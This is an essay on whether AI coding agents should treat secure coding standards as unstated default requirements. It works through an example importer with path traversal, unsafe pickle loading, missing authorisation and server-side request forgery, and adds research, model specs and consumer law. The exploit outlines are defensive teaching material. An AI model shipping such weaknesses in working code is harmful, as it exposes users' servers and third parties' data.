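# Secure coding standards as default requirements for AI coding agents

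## Coding agents, software weaknesses and security standards

A coding agent is a language model that reads a code base, edits files, and runs commands and tests to complete a programming task. Examples include Claude Code, Codex and Cursor's agent mode. Users usually tell an agent what the software should do, such as export a table or show a customer's invoices. They rarely add that one customer must not be able to open another customer's invoices.

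A secure coding standard is a published set of rules, requirements or practices for writing software that resists attack. Several organisations have maintained such standards for many years. Whether an agent should treat some of this guidance as part of a request that doesn't mention it depends partly on what users mean and partly on evidence of what agents do.

### From request to finished change

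The agent starts from a request in ordinary language. It searches the code base for the relevant files, reads them and edits them. Then it runs the program or its tests, reads the error messages and edits again, repeating this loop until the tests pass or it judges the task complete. It returns a set of added and deleted lines to the user, which a developer can merge into the main code. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* notes that by 2026 such tools also install packages, access the network and push branches on their own, and that many developers let them run with automatic approval, so nobody confirms the individual steps.

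A coding agent makes many choices that the request leaves open, such as which library to use, where to store files and how to handle malformed input. Some of these choices affect security. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent makes them implicitly, and that users who check whether a feature works rarely inspect the code.

The tests that guide the loop are mostly functional tests, which check that the program does what the user asked. Security tests check that a given attack on the program fails. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the two by their input, which is valid for functional tests and adversarial for security tests. A program can therefore pass every functional test and still be open to attack.

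Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, give the example of a model that has to write a function to hash passwords, turning each one into a scrambled string that is hard to reverse. The model uses plain SHA-256 without a salt, a random value that makes identical passwords produce different hashes. The function returns the expected string and passes the test, but a thief who copies the database can look up common passwords in a ready-made table. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) makes the same point about programs that reassemble network messages from fragments. The tests check for correct reassembly but not whether the program refuses overlapping fragments. Having the agent write more tests doesn't help much. OWASP warns that a passing test suite gives no independent assurance when the same agent wrote both the code and the tests.

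### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and the published guidance

A weakness is a type of flaw in code or design that can lead to a security failure, such as building a database query from raw user input. A vulnerability is an instance of a weakness that an attacker can exploit in a particular program. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* likewise describes vulnerabilities as resulting from weaknesses. The difference matters because a weakness may not be exploitable everywhere it occurs. For example, an unsafe query in a script that only its author runs may harm no one.

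Three sources of guidance come up often. The Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, is a numbered catalogue of weakness types. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains it with contributors from industry, government and universities. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on application security, including a well-known list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. The CERT coding standards are rules for individual programming languages that the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University publishes.

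The current edition of the catalogue, CWE 5.0, came out on 28 October 2026. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), it has 956 weaknesses among 1,477 entries; most of the other entries group or sort the weaknesses. A CWE number identifies a kind of flaw; OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a known vulnerability in one specific product gets a CVE number instead.

The catalogue describes what goes wrong, while the standards mostly prescribe what to do, but they overlap heavily. MITRE's *About CWE* lists cross-references from the catalogue to the OWASP list and the CERT standards, so a developer who starts from a CWE number can usually find the matching advice.

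### An importer with four weaknesses

Wu and colleagues mention a document importer that handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a crafted one write outside its own directory. A slightly larger importer has room for three more weaknesses. Take a web application in which teams keep shared projects. Its owner asks a coding agent to "let people import a project from an archive, by upload or from a link". An archive is a single file, such as a ZIP file, that packs many others. The application can already export projects this way, and it saves each project's settings with pickle, Python's built-in tool for storing objects. The agent might write this:

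```python
@app.post("/teams/<int:team_id>/import")
@login_required
def import_project(team_id):
    if "link" in request.form:
        data = requests.get(request.form["link"]).content
    else:
        data = request.files["archive"].read()

    project = create_project(team_id)      # makes an empty folder
    with zipfile.ZipFile(io.BytesIO(data)) as archive:
        for item in archive.infolist():
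            if item.is_dir() or item.filename.startswith("__MACOSX/"):
                continue
            target = os.path.join(project.folder, item.filename)
            os.makedirs(os.path.dirname(target), exist_ok=True)
            with open(target, "wb") as out:
                out.write(archive.read(item))

    with open(os.path.join(project.folder, "settings.pickle"), "rb") as f:
        project.settings = pickle.load(f)
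    project.save()
    return redirect(project.url)
```

This code works. When a user uploads an exported project or pastes a link to one, it appears in the team's list a moment later, without the extra files that Apple computers add to ZIP files. The code also contains four weaknesses from the catalogue.

Path traversal (CWE-22) sits in the line that computes `target`. Whoever made the archive also chose the file names in it, and one of them may be `../../app/main.py`. In a path, `..` means the folder above. If the project's folder is `/srv/projects/81`, the program writes to `/srv/app/main.py` and, where the server has permission to do so, overwrites part of the application itself. The repair is to work out where the path really leads and only then to check it:

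```python
root = os.path.realpath(project.folder)
target = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(root, item.filename))
if os.path.commonpath([root, target]) != root:
    abort(400)
```

MITRE's *CWE-22* describes two flawed ways to keep file access within a permitted folder. One is to delete every `../` from the path, but an attacker can write `.../...//`, which becomes `../` after the deletions. The other is to accept any path that begins with the permitted folder, but `/safe_dir/../important.dat` begins with `/safe_dir/` and leads to a file outside it.

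The agent could also have avoided the problem by accident if it had used Python's ready-made `extractall` function for ZIP files, which drops the `..` parts. The loop exists only to skip the Apple clutter. Libraries are a good but imperfect defence. Python's module for tar archives, another common format, has a safety filter that became the default in version 3.14. OSV's *PSF-2025-9* (2025), a public security advisory, describes a flaw in that filter that allowed writes outside the target folder.

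The call to `pickle.load` is unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502). Serialisation packs a program's objects into bytes, and deserialisation rebuilds them. A pickle file can contain instructions for how to rebuild an object, and those instructions can include starting another program. As MITRE's *CWE-502* describes, an attacker can build one that opens a command shell on the server. The malicious file needs no strange name, so the check on paths does nothing against it. The usual repair is a format that holds only data, from which the program fills in a new object field by field:

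```python
with open(os.path.join(project.folder, "settings.json")) as f:
    raw = json.load(f)
project.settings = Settings(title=str(raw["title"]), theme=str(raw["theme"]))
```

The export function then has to write JSON as well, and archives from before the change need converting. MITRE also suggests a cryptographic signature to show that nobody has altered the data. The signature protects only if the program checks it before unpickling. MITRE's example of bad code checks it on the line after.

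Missing authorisation (CWE-862) is harder to point at, because the fault is a line that is not there. The `@login_required` marker makes sure that the visitor has logged in. That is authentication, verifying who somebody is. Authorisation is the further step of deciding whether that person may do this particular thing, and nothing in the function takes it. Any logged-in user can change the team number in the address and put a project into a stranger's workspace. MITRE's *CWE-862* has an older relative of this bug, a bulletin board that checks the visitor's password and then displays whichever private message the visitor asks for by number. In code, the repair is short:

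```python
team = get_team(team_id)
if not team.allows_import(current_user):
    abort(403)
```

The request does not specify whom `allows_import` should permit to import. It might be every member or only the team's owner, and guests might be allowed to look but not add. The agent may find the answer elsewhere in the code base, for instance in the function that handles ordinary file uploads, or it may have to ask.

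The remaining weakness is in the link, which allows server-side request forgery (CWE-918). The server uses `requests.get` to fetch any address the user types, and it does so from inside the company's network. An attacker can supply the address of an internal administration page, or of the service that gives a cloud machine its credentials, and the request gets past a firewall that would have blocked the attacker's own computer. The importer fails on any reply that is not a ZIP file, which limits what the attacker can read. But an internal backup server may well hold ZIP files, and the attacker may be able to work out which internal machines answer from how long an import takes to fail.

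MITRE's *CWE-918* recommends a list of permitted destinations where the developer knows them in advance. If the owner meant "a link to our partner's server", that is the answer. If the owner meant any link, such a list would break the feature, and what remains is to refuse internal addresses:

```python
def refuse_internal(link):
    host = urlparse(link).hostname
    for entry in socket.getaddrinfo(host, None):
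        if not ipaddress.ip_address(entry[4][0]).is_global:
            abort(400)

refuse_internal(link)
data = requests.get(link, allow_redirects=False).content
```

This version is still incomplete. Many legitimate download links redirect to another address, so a usable importer has to follow redirects and repeat the check at each one. An attacker who controls a domain name can also point it to a public address during the check and to an internal one a moment later, so the program has to connect to the exact address it checked. MITRE concedes that attackers can often get around lists of forbidden addresses, but adds that such a list may still be the strongest option available. A firewall rule that blocks the web server from reaching internal machines is a useful second layer of protection, but it is not part of the code the agent was asked to write.

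### Scanning code and attacking a running program

One common way to check whether an importer like this one is secure is to use a scanner, or static analyser, which searches the source code for weaknesses without running it. It typically models how data moves through the program and looks for paths from a source, where outside input enters, to a sink, where that input can do damage. In the importer, `request.form["link"]` is a source and `requests.get` is a sink, with no check on the input between them. The call to `pickle.load` is even easier to find because a rule can match the function's name.

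A missing authorisation check offers no such path. Rahman and colleagues observe that scanners are good at flagging dangerous code, but an absent check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. MITRE likewise rates automated static analysis in its catalogue as highly effective for unsafe deserialisation and request forgery, but of limited effectiveness for missing authorisation. A scanner could report every function that lacks a permission check, but it would raise false alarms for functions that are meant to be open to everyone.

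The alternative is to run the program and attack it. For path traversal, the test uploads an archive that contains `../outside.txt` and looks for that file in the folder above. For missing authorisation, it logs in as a member of one team, imports a project into another, and checks whether the project appears there. Wu and colleagues build their security tests this way, and they accept a test only if it fails on a version of the program with the known vulnerability and passes on the repaired version. Such a test depends on the program's behaviour rather than the appearance of its code, so it passes once the repair blocks the attack. A scanner may still report the line that opens `target` after the repair, because its model does not recognise the new check.

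Someone must write attack tests for each program and already know which attacks to try, whereas a scanner can cover a million lines overnight. Passing the tests shows only that those attacks failed, and a different one might succeed. Someone must also decide the policy being tested, such as the rule in the authorisation test above that members of one team may not import into another. How a paper defines "secure" therefore affects what its results show. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the word for code that passes all the attack tests for its task, and warns that its figures are not directly comparable with counts of scanner warnings. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) also accepts other evidence, such as expert review or a documented combination of scanners, provided that it suits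 the attacks in question.

Security test results are misleading on their own, though, because a program that does nothing is very hard to attack. An importer that rejects every archive passes all the tests described here. The measure that avoids this is the secure-and-working rate, the share of tasks on which the code passes both the functional and the security tests:

secure-and-working rate = (tasks that pass both kinds of test) ÷ (all tasks)

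The same program has to pass both the functional and the security tests. Suppose an agent writes programs for ten tasks. Eight pass the functional tests and five pass the security tests, but two of those five fail the functional tests, so only three pass both. Averaging the 80% and 50% pass rates gives 65%, although only 30% of the programs are both working and secure.

Results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Some researchers let a model write several programs for each task and count a success if any one of them passes both kinds of test. This shows what the model can do but overstates what users would get, because picking out the good program requires security tests that ordinary projects rarely have. Wu and colleagues allow one attempt per task, reasoning that people who use coding agents expect the first answer to work.

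## What it means for security to be required by default

The importer's owner never prohibited members of one team from importing into another team's workspace, but a tester treats such an import as a bug. This is fair only if a request can include unwritten requirements and there is some way to tell which ones it includes and when they stop applying.

### Stated, default, mandatory and merely advisable

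A default requirement applies to a task without being stated, unless the user sets it aside. The idea is older than coding agents. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory". *Requirement*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces this definition with a note that "generally implied" refers to custom or common practice among the people concerned. Default requirements are generally implied in this sense.

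Burnay, Jureta and Faulkner (2012), in *Context-Driven Elicitation of Default Requirements*, offer a more exact form. They study the assumptions that clients make but never mention to the engineers who build their software, and they describe these with default logic, a formal system for conclusions that hold until something contradicts them. Someone who hears that an animal is a bird may conclude that it flies, and drops the conclusion on learning that it is a penguin. A rule of this sort has three parts, which for the importer look like this:

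- Prerequisite: people whom the owner does not control can supply archives.
- Consistency test: nothing the agent knows about the task rules out a check on the paths.
- Conclusion: the importer must check the paths.

The requirement doesn't apply if the importer only ever receives archives that the owner made, because the prerequisite fails. It also doesn't apply if the owner has set it aside by saying that archives may write anywhere on the disk, because the consistency test then fails. Burnay and colleagues advise engineers to record the conditions under which a default holds, since a list of every case it covers could be endless.

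| Kind | Where it comes from | Can the user waive it? | Example in the importer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated requirement | The user's own words | Yes, by changing the request | Accept an upload or a link |
| Default requirement | Common practice, without anyone stating it | Yes, by setting it aside | Keep every file inside the project's folder |
| Mandatory rule | Law, or someone with authority over the user | No | Store customers' files only in the country that the company's contracts name |
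| Good advice | Practice beyond what the user would take for granted | There is nothing to waive | Keep a log of who imported what |

According to Ayres (2012), in *Regulating Opt-Out*, the usual reasons for making a rule mandatory in contract law are to prevent harm to outsiders and to protect people from their own choices. Harm to outsiders matters more for coding agents, because a developer who may risk their own private photo collection has no right to risk the medical records of a clinic's patients.

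The line between a requirement and good advice is less clear. In another note that ERA reproduces, ISO accepts that meeting all the stated, implied and obligatory requirements may not be enough to satisfy a customer. In *The Security Decisions AI Agents Make*, Vaughan summarises a test from early 2026 in which Claude Code and Codex built the same web application in twelve sessions. The applications accepted one-character passwords, and none limited how many requests a visitor could send. Most owners of a public online shop would call accepting such passwords a defect, but whether they would say the same about the missing limit depends much more on the site.

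### Complying, asking and disclosing

A default requirement can give an agent any of three duties: to meet the requirement, to ask about it, or to disclose that it did not meet it. A duty here means a behaviour that the agent's user should be able to count on.

The agent should add the path check without asking the owner. The fix takes a few lines and doesn't break any legitimate archive. Asking would waste the owner's time, because the only sensible answer is to prevent strangers from overwriting the application.

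Permission to import has no single sensible answer, so the agent should first look in the code base. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested whether models look for context in this way. They gave 16 models simple requests in a simulated phone environment, with hidden constraints that the agent could discover by exploring. One request was to forward an email thread to a new vendor, but the thread contained internal comments on pricing that the vendor should not see. The best model met every criterion in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. This measure is harsh because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter discarded any scenario that all their leading models passed. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested. Still, the result suggests that an agent can have the relevant facts available and not look for them.

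If the search leaves several plausible answers and a wrong one would be harmful, the agent should ask the user. If the user has turned on automatic approval and is away, the agent can choose the narrower permission and mention it in its final message. The narrower choice makes a mistake easier to discover, because a member who cannot import will complain within a day, while a stranger who can import has no reason to complain.

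*AssumptionMiner* (2026) defines an assumption in generated code as implicit if the user did not state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and some alternative would also satisfy the request but behave differently on at least one input that the request does not exclude. Its example is the choice between MD5 and bcrypt, a weak and a strong method of hashing passwords. The importer's missing permission check also fits the definition, because a version restricted to members would behave differently for outsiders. *AssumptionMiner* proposes that the model disclose such assumptions by listing them next to the code, each with a description, the lines it affects and the alternatives.

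An agent may have something to disclose even when it has complied. If it makes the importer refuse internal addresses and doesn't mention this, an employee who tries to fetch archives from the company's own file server will not know why the import fails. But disclosure is a poor replacement for compliance. A note that the importer "does not validate archive paths" helps only a reader who already knows what can go wrong.

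### Why silence should include security

People who hire other people rely on unstated terms all the time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, imagine a worker who earns a fee for every box carried across a room. The contract does not mention vases, yet when a vase stands in the way, the worker walks around it, because law and custom supply the missing term. A robot that receives a reward only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. The same reasoning applied to security gives an argument with four premises:

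1. Requests for software are always incomplete.
2. Code that works but that an attacker can exploit usually defeats the user's purpose.
3. The missing security terms are published and widely accepted.
4. The agent can apply those terms more cheaply than the user can state them.

If all four are true, an agent should read silence about security as including those terms.

Few people would dispute that requests are incomplete. Drawing on the economics of contracts, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that nobody can foresee every circumstance, and that writing down even the foreseeable ones takes more effort than it is worth. Burnay and colleagues add that clients may not be aware of their own assumptions. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), an interview study, reports that engineers who could name common classes of vulnerability still didn't mention them in their requests.

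Silence can also be deliberate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that parties often leave a term open because they plan to settle it once they know more, and the engineers in the interviews meant to catch security problems in review. It can be reasonable to see whether anybody uses the import feature before securing it. But postponing is harmless only if the later step happens and takes no more work than it would have at the start. Replacing the importer's pickle files with JSON means changing a few lines on the first day, but a year later it means converting every archive that customers have saved. A user who plans to add security later can say so in a few words, and otherwise the agent cannot tell that plan from an oversight.

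Exploitable code usually defeats the purpose because users rarely want only the bare function. The importer's owner wants customers to be able to move their projects, but gains little if one of those customers can use the importer to take over the server. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, argues that software needs to be good enough for its task, and places applications on two scales: how bad a failure would be, and how likely a person is to notice trouble in time to intervene. By that measure, a script that renames a folder of holiday photos and is then deleted needs very little protection. It is still not an exception to the default. Only its author supplies the file names, so the prerequisite isn't met and there is no requirement to set aside. Scripts can stay in use longer than their authors intended, and Shaw warns that successful products tend to take on new responsibilities,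 so the confidence they need should rise as well.

Wide acceptance is harder to defend as a premise. Almost everyone agrees that weaknesses such as path traversal are bad, but not on every rule written to prevent them, and a rule can conflict with the task. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) gave models security requirements from Farinha's own manual before they wrote code. In one run of 28 web applications, the model failed the functional tests on six that it had passed without the requirements. Two of the six had plain coding errors, and the other four were stricter than the task needed. One would not start with the 11-character secret that the benchmark provided, and another required passwords of at least eight characters where the test used `pass1`. A third rejected an unknown field, and the fourth rejected a request that did not declare its content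 type.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give a more general reason to distrust fixed norms. They think it is impossible to build a community's particular norms into a machine, and want machines that can consult such norms in context. For example, a robot carrying boxes should normally avoid knocking over a vase in its path, but if the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase.

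Unlike a fixed norm, a default gives way when it conflicts with a stated requirement. Often the two are compatible. For example, the importer can accept links to any public site and refuse only internal addresses. Farinha also points out that the tests in question relied on values the task never mentioned, so a user who had not asked for five-character passwords might be glad if the agent disallowed them. In a live system, the same change would lock out existing customers if it applied to their old passwords. An agent that reads the existing tests and data has a good chance of noticing this problem before it makes the change.

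The argument that security by default saves effort comes from contract theory. *Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2020) describes the traditional view that a default rule should match what most parties want, because otherwise they have to spend effort disclaiming it. To state the importer's missing security requirements, the owner would have to know that `..` in a path refers to the parent directory and that loading a pickle file can start programs. A language model can supply this information, and the path check takes four lines of code.

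Farinha separates capability failures, where the model cannot write the secure version, from specification failures, where it could have but did not infer that security was needed. As a remedy, Farinha proposes that the organisation rate each application by exposure, sensitive data and impact, then give the agent the requirements for that level. This works well for a company with a security team, but a tennis club treasurer who asks for a booking site has only the agent's judgement to rely on.

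Security also adds work even when the agent writes the code, because somebody has to read and maintain each extra check. Some users would rather have a rough version in an hour than a careful one tomorrow, and they can say so in a few words. Without the default, users who do want security would have to ask for protection against dangers they may never have heard of. The case for the default is clearest where the protection is small. A full login system with password resets and confirmation emails may be larger than the application it protects, so the agent should ask before building one that the user did not request.

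The agent may also guess wrong about how the software is deployed. Mistaking an internal tool for a public site adds some unnecessary checks, but the opposite mistake could lead to the owner losing the database. When the evidence is unclear, the agent should therefore assume the software is public, include protections that are easy to add, and ask about harder ones. It can often avoid asking by looking for a deployment file or the address of a production database.

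Given these replies, the argument supports requiring only the protections that add little burden in the situation and that few users in it would refuse, rather than instructing the agent to follow a whole standard. For other protections, the agent has reason to ask the user or disclose its choice.

### What counts as setting the default aside

Ayres uses the term "altering rules" for the conditions under which people can replace a default. American commercial law, for instance, gives buyers an implied warranty of merchantability, which is roughly a promise that goods are fit for ordinary use. A seller can exclude it with a disclaimer that mentions "merchantability" or by offering the goods "with all faults". Coding agents have no such settled phrases to rely on, so they have to judge from the user's words and the setting whether the user meant to give up a particular protection.

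Suppose a developer asks for a prototype of the project-sharing application that will run only on a laptop. The agent can leave out the login, since nobody else can reach the program. It still has to include the path check, because the developer may well test the importer with an archive from the internet, and a malicious archive can do damage on a laptop too. Two months later, the developer asks the agent to put the prototype online. The login is now required by default, without anyone having to restate it, but the agent may be working in a new session with no record of the earlier decision. When it builds the prototype, it can prepare for this by accepting connections only from the same computer and explaining why in a comment on the line of code that sets this limit. Whoever deploys the program then has to change that line and will see the comment. To keep the online version open to everyone,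 the developer would have to make a new request that specifically covers that version.

If a teacher asks for a small web shop with an SQL injection flaw so that students can practise finding it, the flaw is a requirement, and an agent that quietly fixes it has failed the task. The secure default still applies to everything else, so the agent should isolate the shop from the school's other systems and fill it with invented customers. If the teacher asks only for "something vulnerable", the agent can choose the flaws and list them in a separate answer sheet. A teaching purpose alone doesn't justify insecure code. A tutorial on file uploads, for example, should follow the default because its readers will copy the code into real sites.

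The instruction to "match the existing style" is more ambiguous when the existing code is insecure. Suppose the code base builds its database queries by joining strings, as in the first line below, and the user wants one more query. The second line keeps the same helper function and layout but passes the name separately, so that the database never treats it as part of the command:

```python
rows = db.run("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")
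rows = db.run("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = %s", [name])
```

Developers normally use "style" for naming, layout and the choice of libraries, and the second line is consistent with all of these. A hundred queries of the first kind show only what the developers did, because developers who didn't know about the flaw would have written the same ones. This weakens the analogy with contract law, where Ayres observes that the parties' past dealings can affect what it takes to displace a default. A comment explaining why the team accepts the risk would set the default aside, and so would an instruction to join strings until the team replaces the helper next month.

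If `db.run` accepts only a single string, writing the query securely is harder because it requires changing a function that the whole application uses. The agent could add an optional second argument that leaves existing calls untouched, or ask first if even that seems risky. Either way, it should tell the user that the older queries have the same flaw, and change them only if the user wants it to.

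A user who says "Skip the login for now" has named the protection, so the agent should not build one. But the user may not have seen the consequence. Without a login, the program cannot tell visitors apart, so it cannot enforce any rule about who may see which invoice. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar call defaults "slippery" when opting out takes little effort but an informed decision takes a lot of knowledge. A login fits that description, since the user can decline it in five words without knowing what it protects. Their example is retirement saving in the United States, where about 60% of employees opted out of a default of saving nothing and a similar share opted out of a default of saving 3% of their pay. Many in both groups had only a vague sense that the default was wrong for them.

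One response is to make people confirm the choice. Ayres gives a model of when this is worthwhile. Leaving out a small term for the people who stop opting out, a confirmation pays if:

(extra cost per person × people who opt out) + (correct opt-outs deterred × cost of each) < (mistaken opt-outs prevented × cost of each)

Suppose 100 users ask an agent to skip the login, and ten of them will later expose real data without realising it. A confirmation that takes each user half a minute takes 50 minutes in all. If two of the ten change their minds and nobody else does, the confirmation saves time overall as long as each exposed application would take up more than 25 minutes of its owner's time. Most would take up far more. But this holds only if people read the question. Ayres notes that users who repeatedly meet the same confirmation learn to dismiss it by reflex, and quotes an admission in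 Microsoft's own design guidelines that Windows programs warn too much.

In a local prototype, then, the agent should skip the login and add a one-sentence warning, for instance that anyone who can open the address will be able to read every invoice. It should stop and ask only when it finds signs of real exposure, such as a public domain name or a connection to the production database. In those cases the five words are too vague to count as permission, and the user would have to confirm that strangers may read the invoices. Even that might not be enough, because the customers in those invoices have not agreed to let strangers read them.

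## What users may reasonably expect

The word "expect" can express a prediction or a demand. People can predict that a coding agent will leave security holes in an import feature and still blame the agent for them. Research on users mostly concerns predictions, while the law on quality and product safety concerns demands. Developers' documents contain some of both, since they describe careful behaviour in one place and disclaim responsibility for the result in another.

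### An early experiment on confidence

The best-known study of users predates coding agents. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people short programming tasks in which security mistakes are common. They randomly assigned 33 to have access to an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 to work without one. Both groups could search the web. About two thirds of the participants were undergraduates, and 15% wrote code professionally. The researchers rated the security of all solutions to five of the six tasks, excluding the sixth because its wording was too vague.

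| Task | Secure solutions with the assistant | Secure solutions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The file task is a smaller version of the importer's path problem. One participant told the assistant not to open files outside `/safedir`, received a function that only checked whether the path began with `/safedir`, and accepted it. That check is one of the two flawed checks MITRE describes. Participants who solved the task securely tended to know already that a program must resolve the path before checking it, or to learn this from the web.

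On every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. In the file task, those who wrote insecure code rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those who wrote secure code. One participant who was unsure about a cryptographic key said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now".

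The study's evidence on security is weaker than its reputation suggests. The abstract describes the assistant group's code as significantly less secure, but when Perry and colleagues pooled the five tasks and controlled for experience and security training, the difference had a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual threshold for significance. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) contrasts the study with an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, in which people who wrote C with an assistant produced only 10% more security bugs.

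The participants also knew that the problems were "security-related", so the study cannot show what happens when nobody mentions security. Codex is now many model generations old. The finding about confidence is the more useful one today, because users of agents have even less contact with the code they would have to judge.

### People who rarely read the code

In February 2025, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for accepting AI-generated code with little inspection. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that the term now covers most software development by conversation. It includes professionals who run agents in an editor or terminal, and non-programmers who build applications on platforms such as Bolt and Replit. Professionals may be able to check the code for vulnerabilities that non-programmers might miss.

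*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reviews 101 blog posts, videos and similar informal sources, which contain 518 first-hand accounts. Many users skipped testing, trusted the output uncritically, or asked the AI to check its own work. The review calls people who can build an application but not debug it "vulnerable developers". Informal accounts over-represent people who like to write about their projects, so the review is better evidence that these habits exist than of how common they are.

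By contrast, the experienced developers in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) kept control of the work and used quality checks such as testing. That paper also cites a study in which 75% of developers said they read every line of AI-generated code. People may overstate their diligence in such surveys, and the figure comes from a time when agents produced less code. Professionals also seem to expect flaws. In a survey by the security company Snyk, cited in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, 56.4% of software professionals said that insecure suggestions were common.

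These studies record what people do and how far they trust the output, but not what level of security they think they are owed. Someone who skips the review may trust the agent, not care, or have no way to check. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) bases its benchmark, SusVibes, on the assumption that users know which feature they want but not how to avoid security risks. This is plausible, but it is not a finding about users. A better study would show people a working importer with a security flaw, explain in plain words how a stranger could exploit it, and ask whether the importer was what they had asked for.

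Users who trust an agent to write secure code would often be wrong. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) found that leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten SusVibes tasks. Whether users can fairly demand better depends on other things, including what the agent's developers have told them.

### What developers say about unstated standards

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It instructs them to interpret requests in light of "plausible implicit goals" and to consider the preferences of third parties. In the importer's case, these include customers with files on the server. The standard for code is much lower, requiring only that code meant for use should typically run without syntax errors. The importer meets that standard despite its four weaknesses.

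In one of its examples, a developer asks for type annotations on a function that already contains a bug, and wants only the code back, for use by another program. The model should leave the bug in. If a person makes the same request in a chat, the model should still leave the bug but mention it. This applies quite well to insecure queries already in a code base, but not to a new importer, whose flaws would be the agent's own mistakes.

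The document also ranks instructions by how easily users can override them. Context alone can override a "guideline", such as a rule about tone, but only an explicit instruction can override a "user-level" default. OpenAI places the rule against factual and reasoning errors at user level. If a missing path check counts as such an error, a casual request for "just something quick" would not be enough to waive the check. That request might be enough if secure coding is treated as a matter of style, and therefore as a guideline. OpenAI could settle this by adding a sentence that assigns common security protections to one level.

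Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the idea of a default requirement. It describes "background desiderata", implicit standards that users may not mention even if asked about their goals. For example, a user probably doesn't want Claude to switch to another programming language. The path check fits this definition equally well, because an owner who has never heard of path traversal cannot list it as a goal. Under "final goals", the document says that because the user probably wants the whole program to work, Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants to fix a bug, it should voice its concerns and then respect the user's decision.

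Neither company presents its document as a guarantee. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Model Spec usually describes behaviour zero to three months ahead of current models. It adds that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature, which gives users a reason to cite the document when they complain. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that the August 2026 update to the Model Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

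The terms of service are much less encouraging. OpenAI's terms for American users in force in 2025 offered the service "as is", disclaimed any warranty of merchantability or fitness for a particular purpose, and made users bear the risk of relying on the output. They limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or a year's payments. Anthropic's consumer terms also disclaim warranties for the output, and its Claude Code documentation makes users responsible for reviewing proposed code before approving it.

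Terms of service are compatible with the behavioural documents because they mainly settle who pays when something goes wrong, while the behavioural documents describe what the agent should do. A locksmith may refuse to insure the contents of a house but should still fit the lock properly. The weak point is relying on users to review the code. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found that many agents leave security review, deployment and maintenance to the user, including users who lack the expertise. A general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't identify the mistakes in their code.

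### Implied terms of quality, fitness and care

Many legal systems add terms to a contract that neither side wrote down. Under the United Kingdom's Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content that a trader sells to a consumer must be of satisfactory quality, meaning the standard a reasonable person would accept given its description, price and other circumstances. It must also be fit for any particular purpose the consumer made known beforehand. Traders must provide services with reasonable care and skill. American law adds similar warranties to sales of goods, but courts have had to decide case by case whether software counts as goods.

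These rules predate coding agents, so how they apply to an agent's code is debatable. A company could answer a complaint about quality by saying that it sold access to a tool and not the code, just as a shop that rents out a drill doesn't sell the shelves its customers put up, though an agent does far more of the work than a drill. The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019, which also protects consumers, expressly covers digital content that a trader develops to the consumer's specifications. It requires digital content to have the qualities, including security, that are normal for products of the same type and that the consumer may reasonably expect.

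The result then depends on what "the same type" means. If courts compare the importer with other AI-generated code, which often works but is insecure, the standard drops. If they compare it with other web applications that accept files from strangers, an importer that lets a stranger overwrite the server falls short. The second comparison seems better, because the consumer wanted an application and an attacker can exploit the flaw whoever wrote the code. Both the British and the EU rules also take account of a trader's public statements, especially in advertising, so a company that advertises "production-ready apps" makes a low standard harder to defend.

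Fitness for a particular purpose matters most when the request states the purpose, as in "a site where my patients can send me their records". A company seems to have little ground to object that the user told only a machine when it put the machine there to take instructions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information that its website chatbot had given a passenger. The case concerned a misleading statement rather than defective work, but the tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

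Reasonable care and skill is a standard for how someone works, not for the result. An insecure importer would not by itself prove that a developer was careless, just as a patient's death does not by itself prove that a surgeon was. The user would have to show that the company did less than a competent provider does, for instance by releasing an agent without testing it for common weaknesses. Such tests are now public and cheap to run, so a company would have little excuse for not knowing about those weaknesses.

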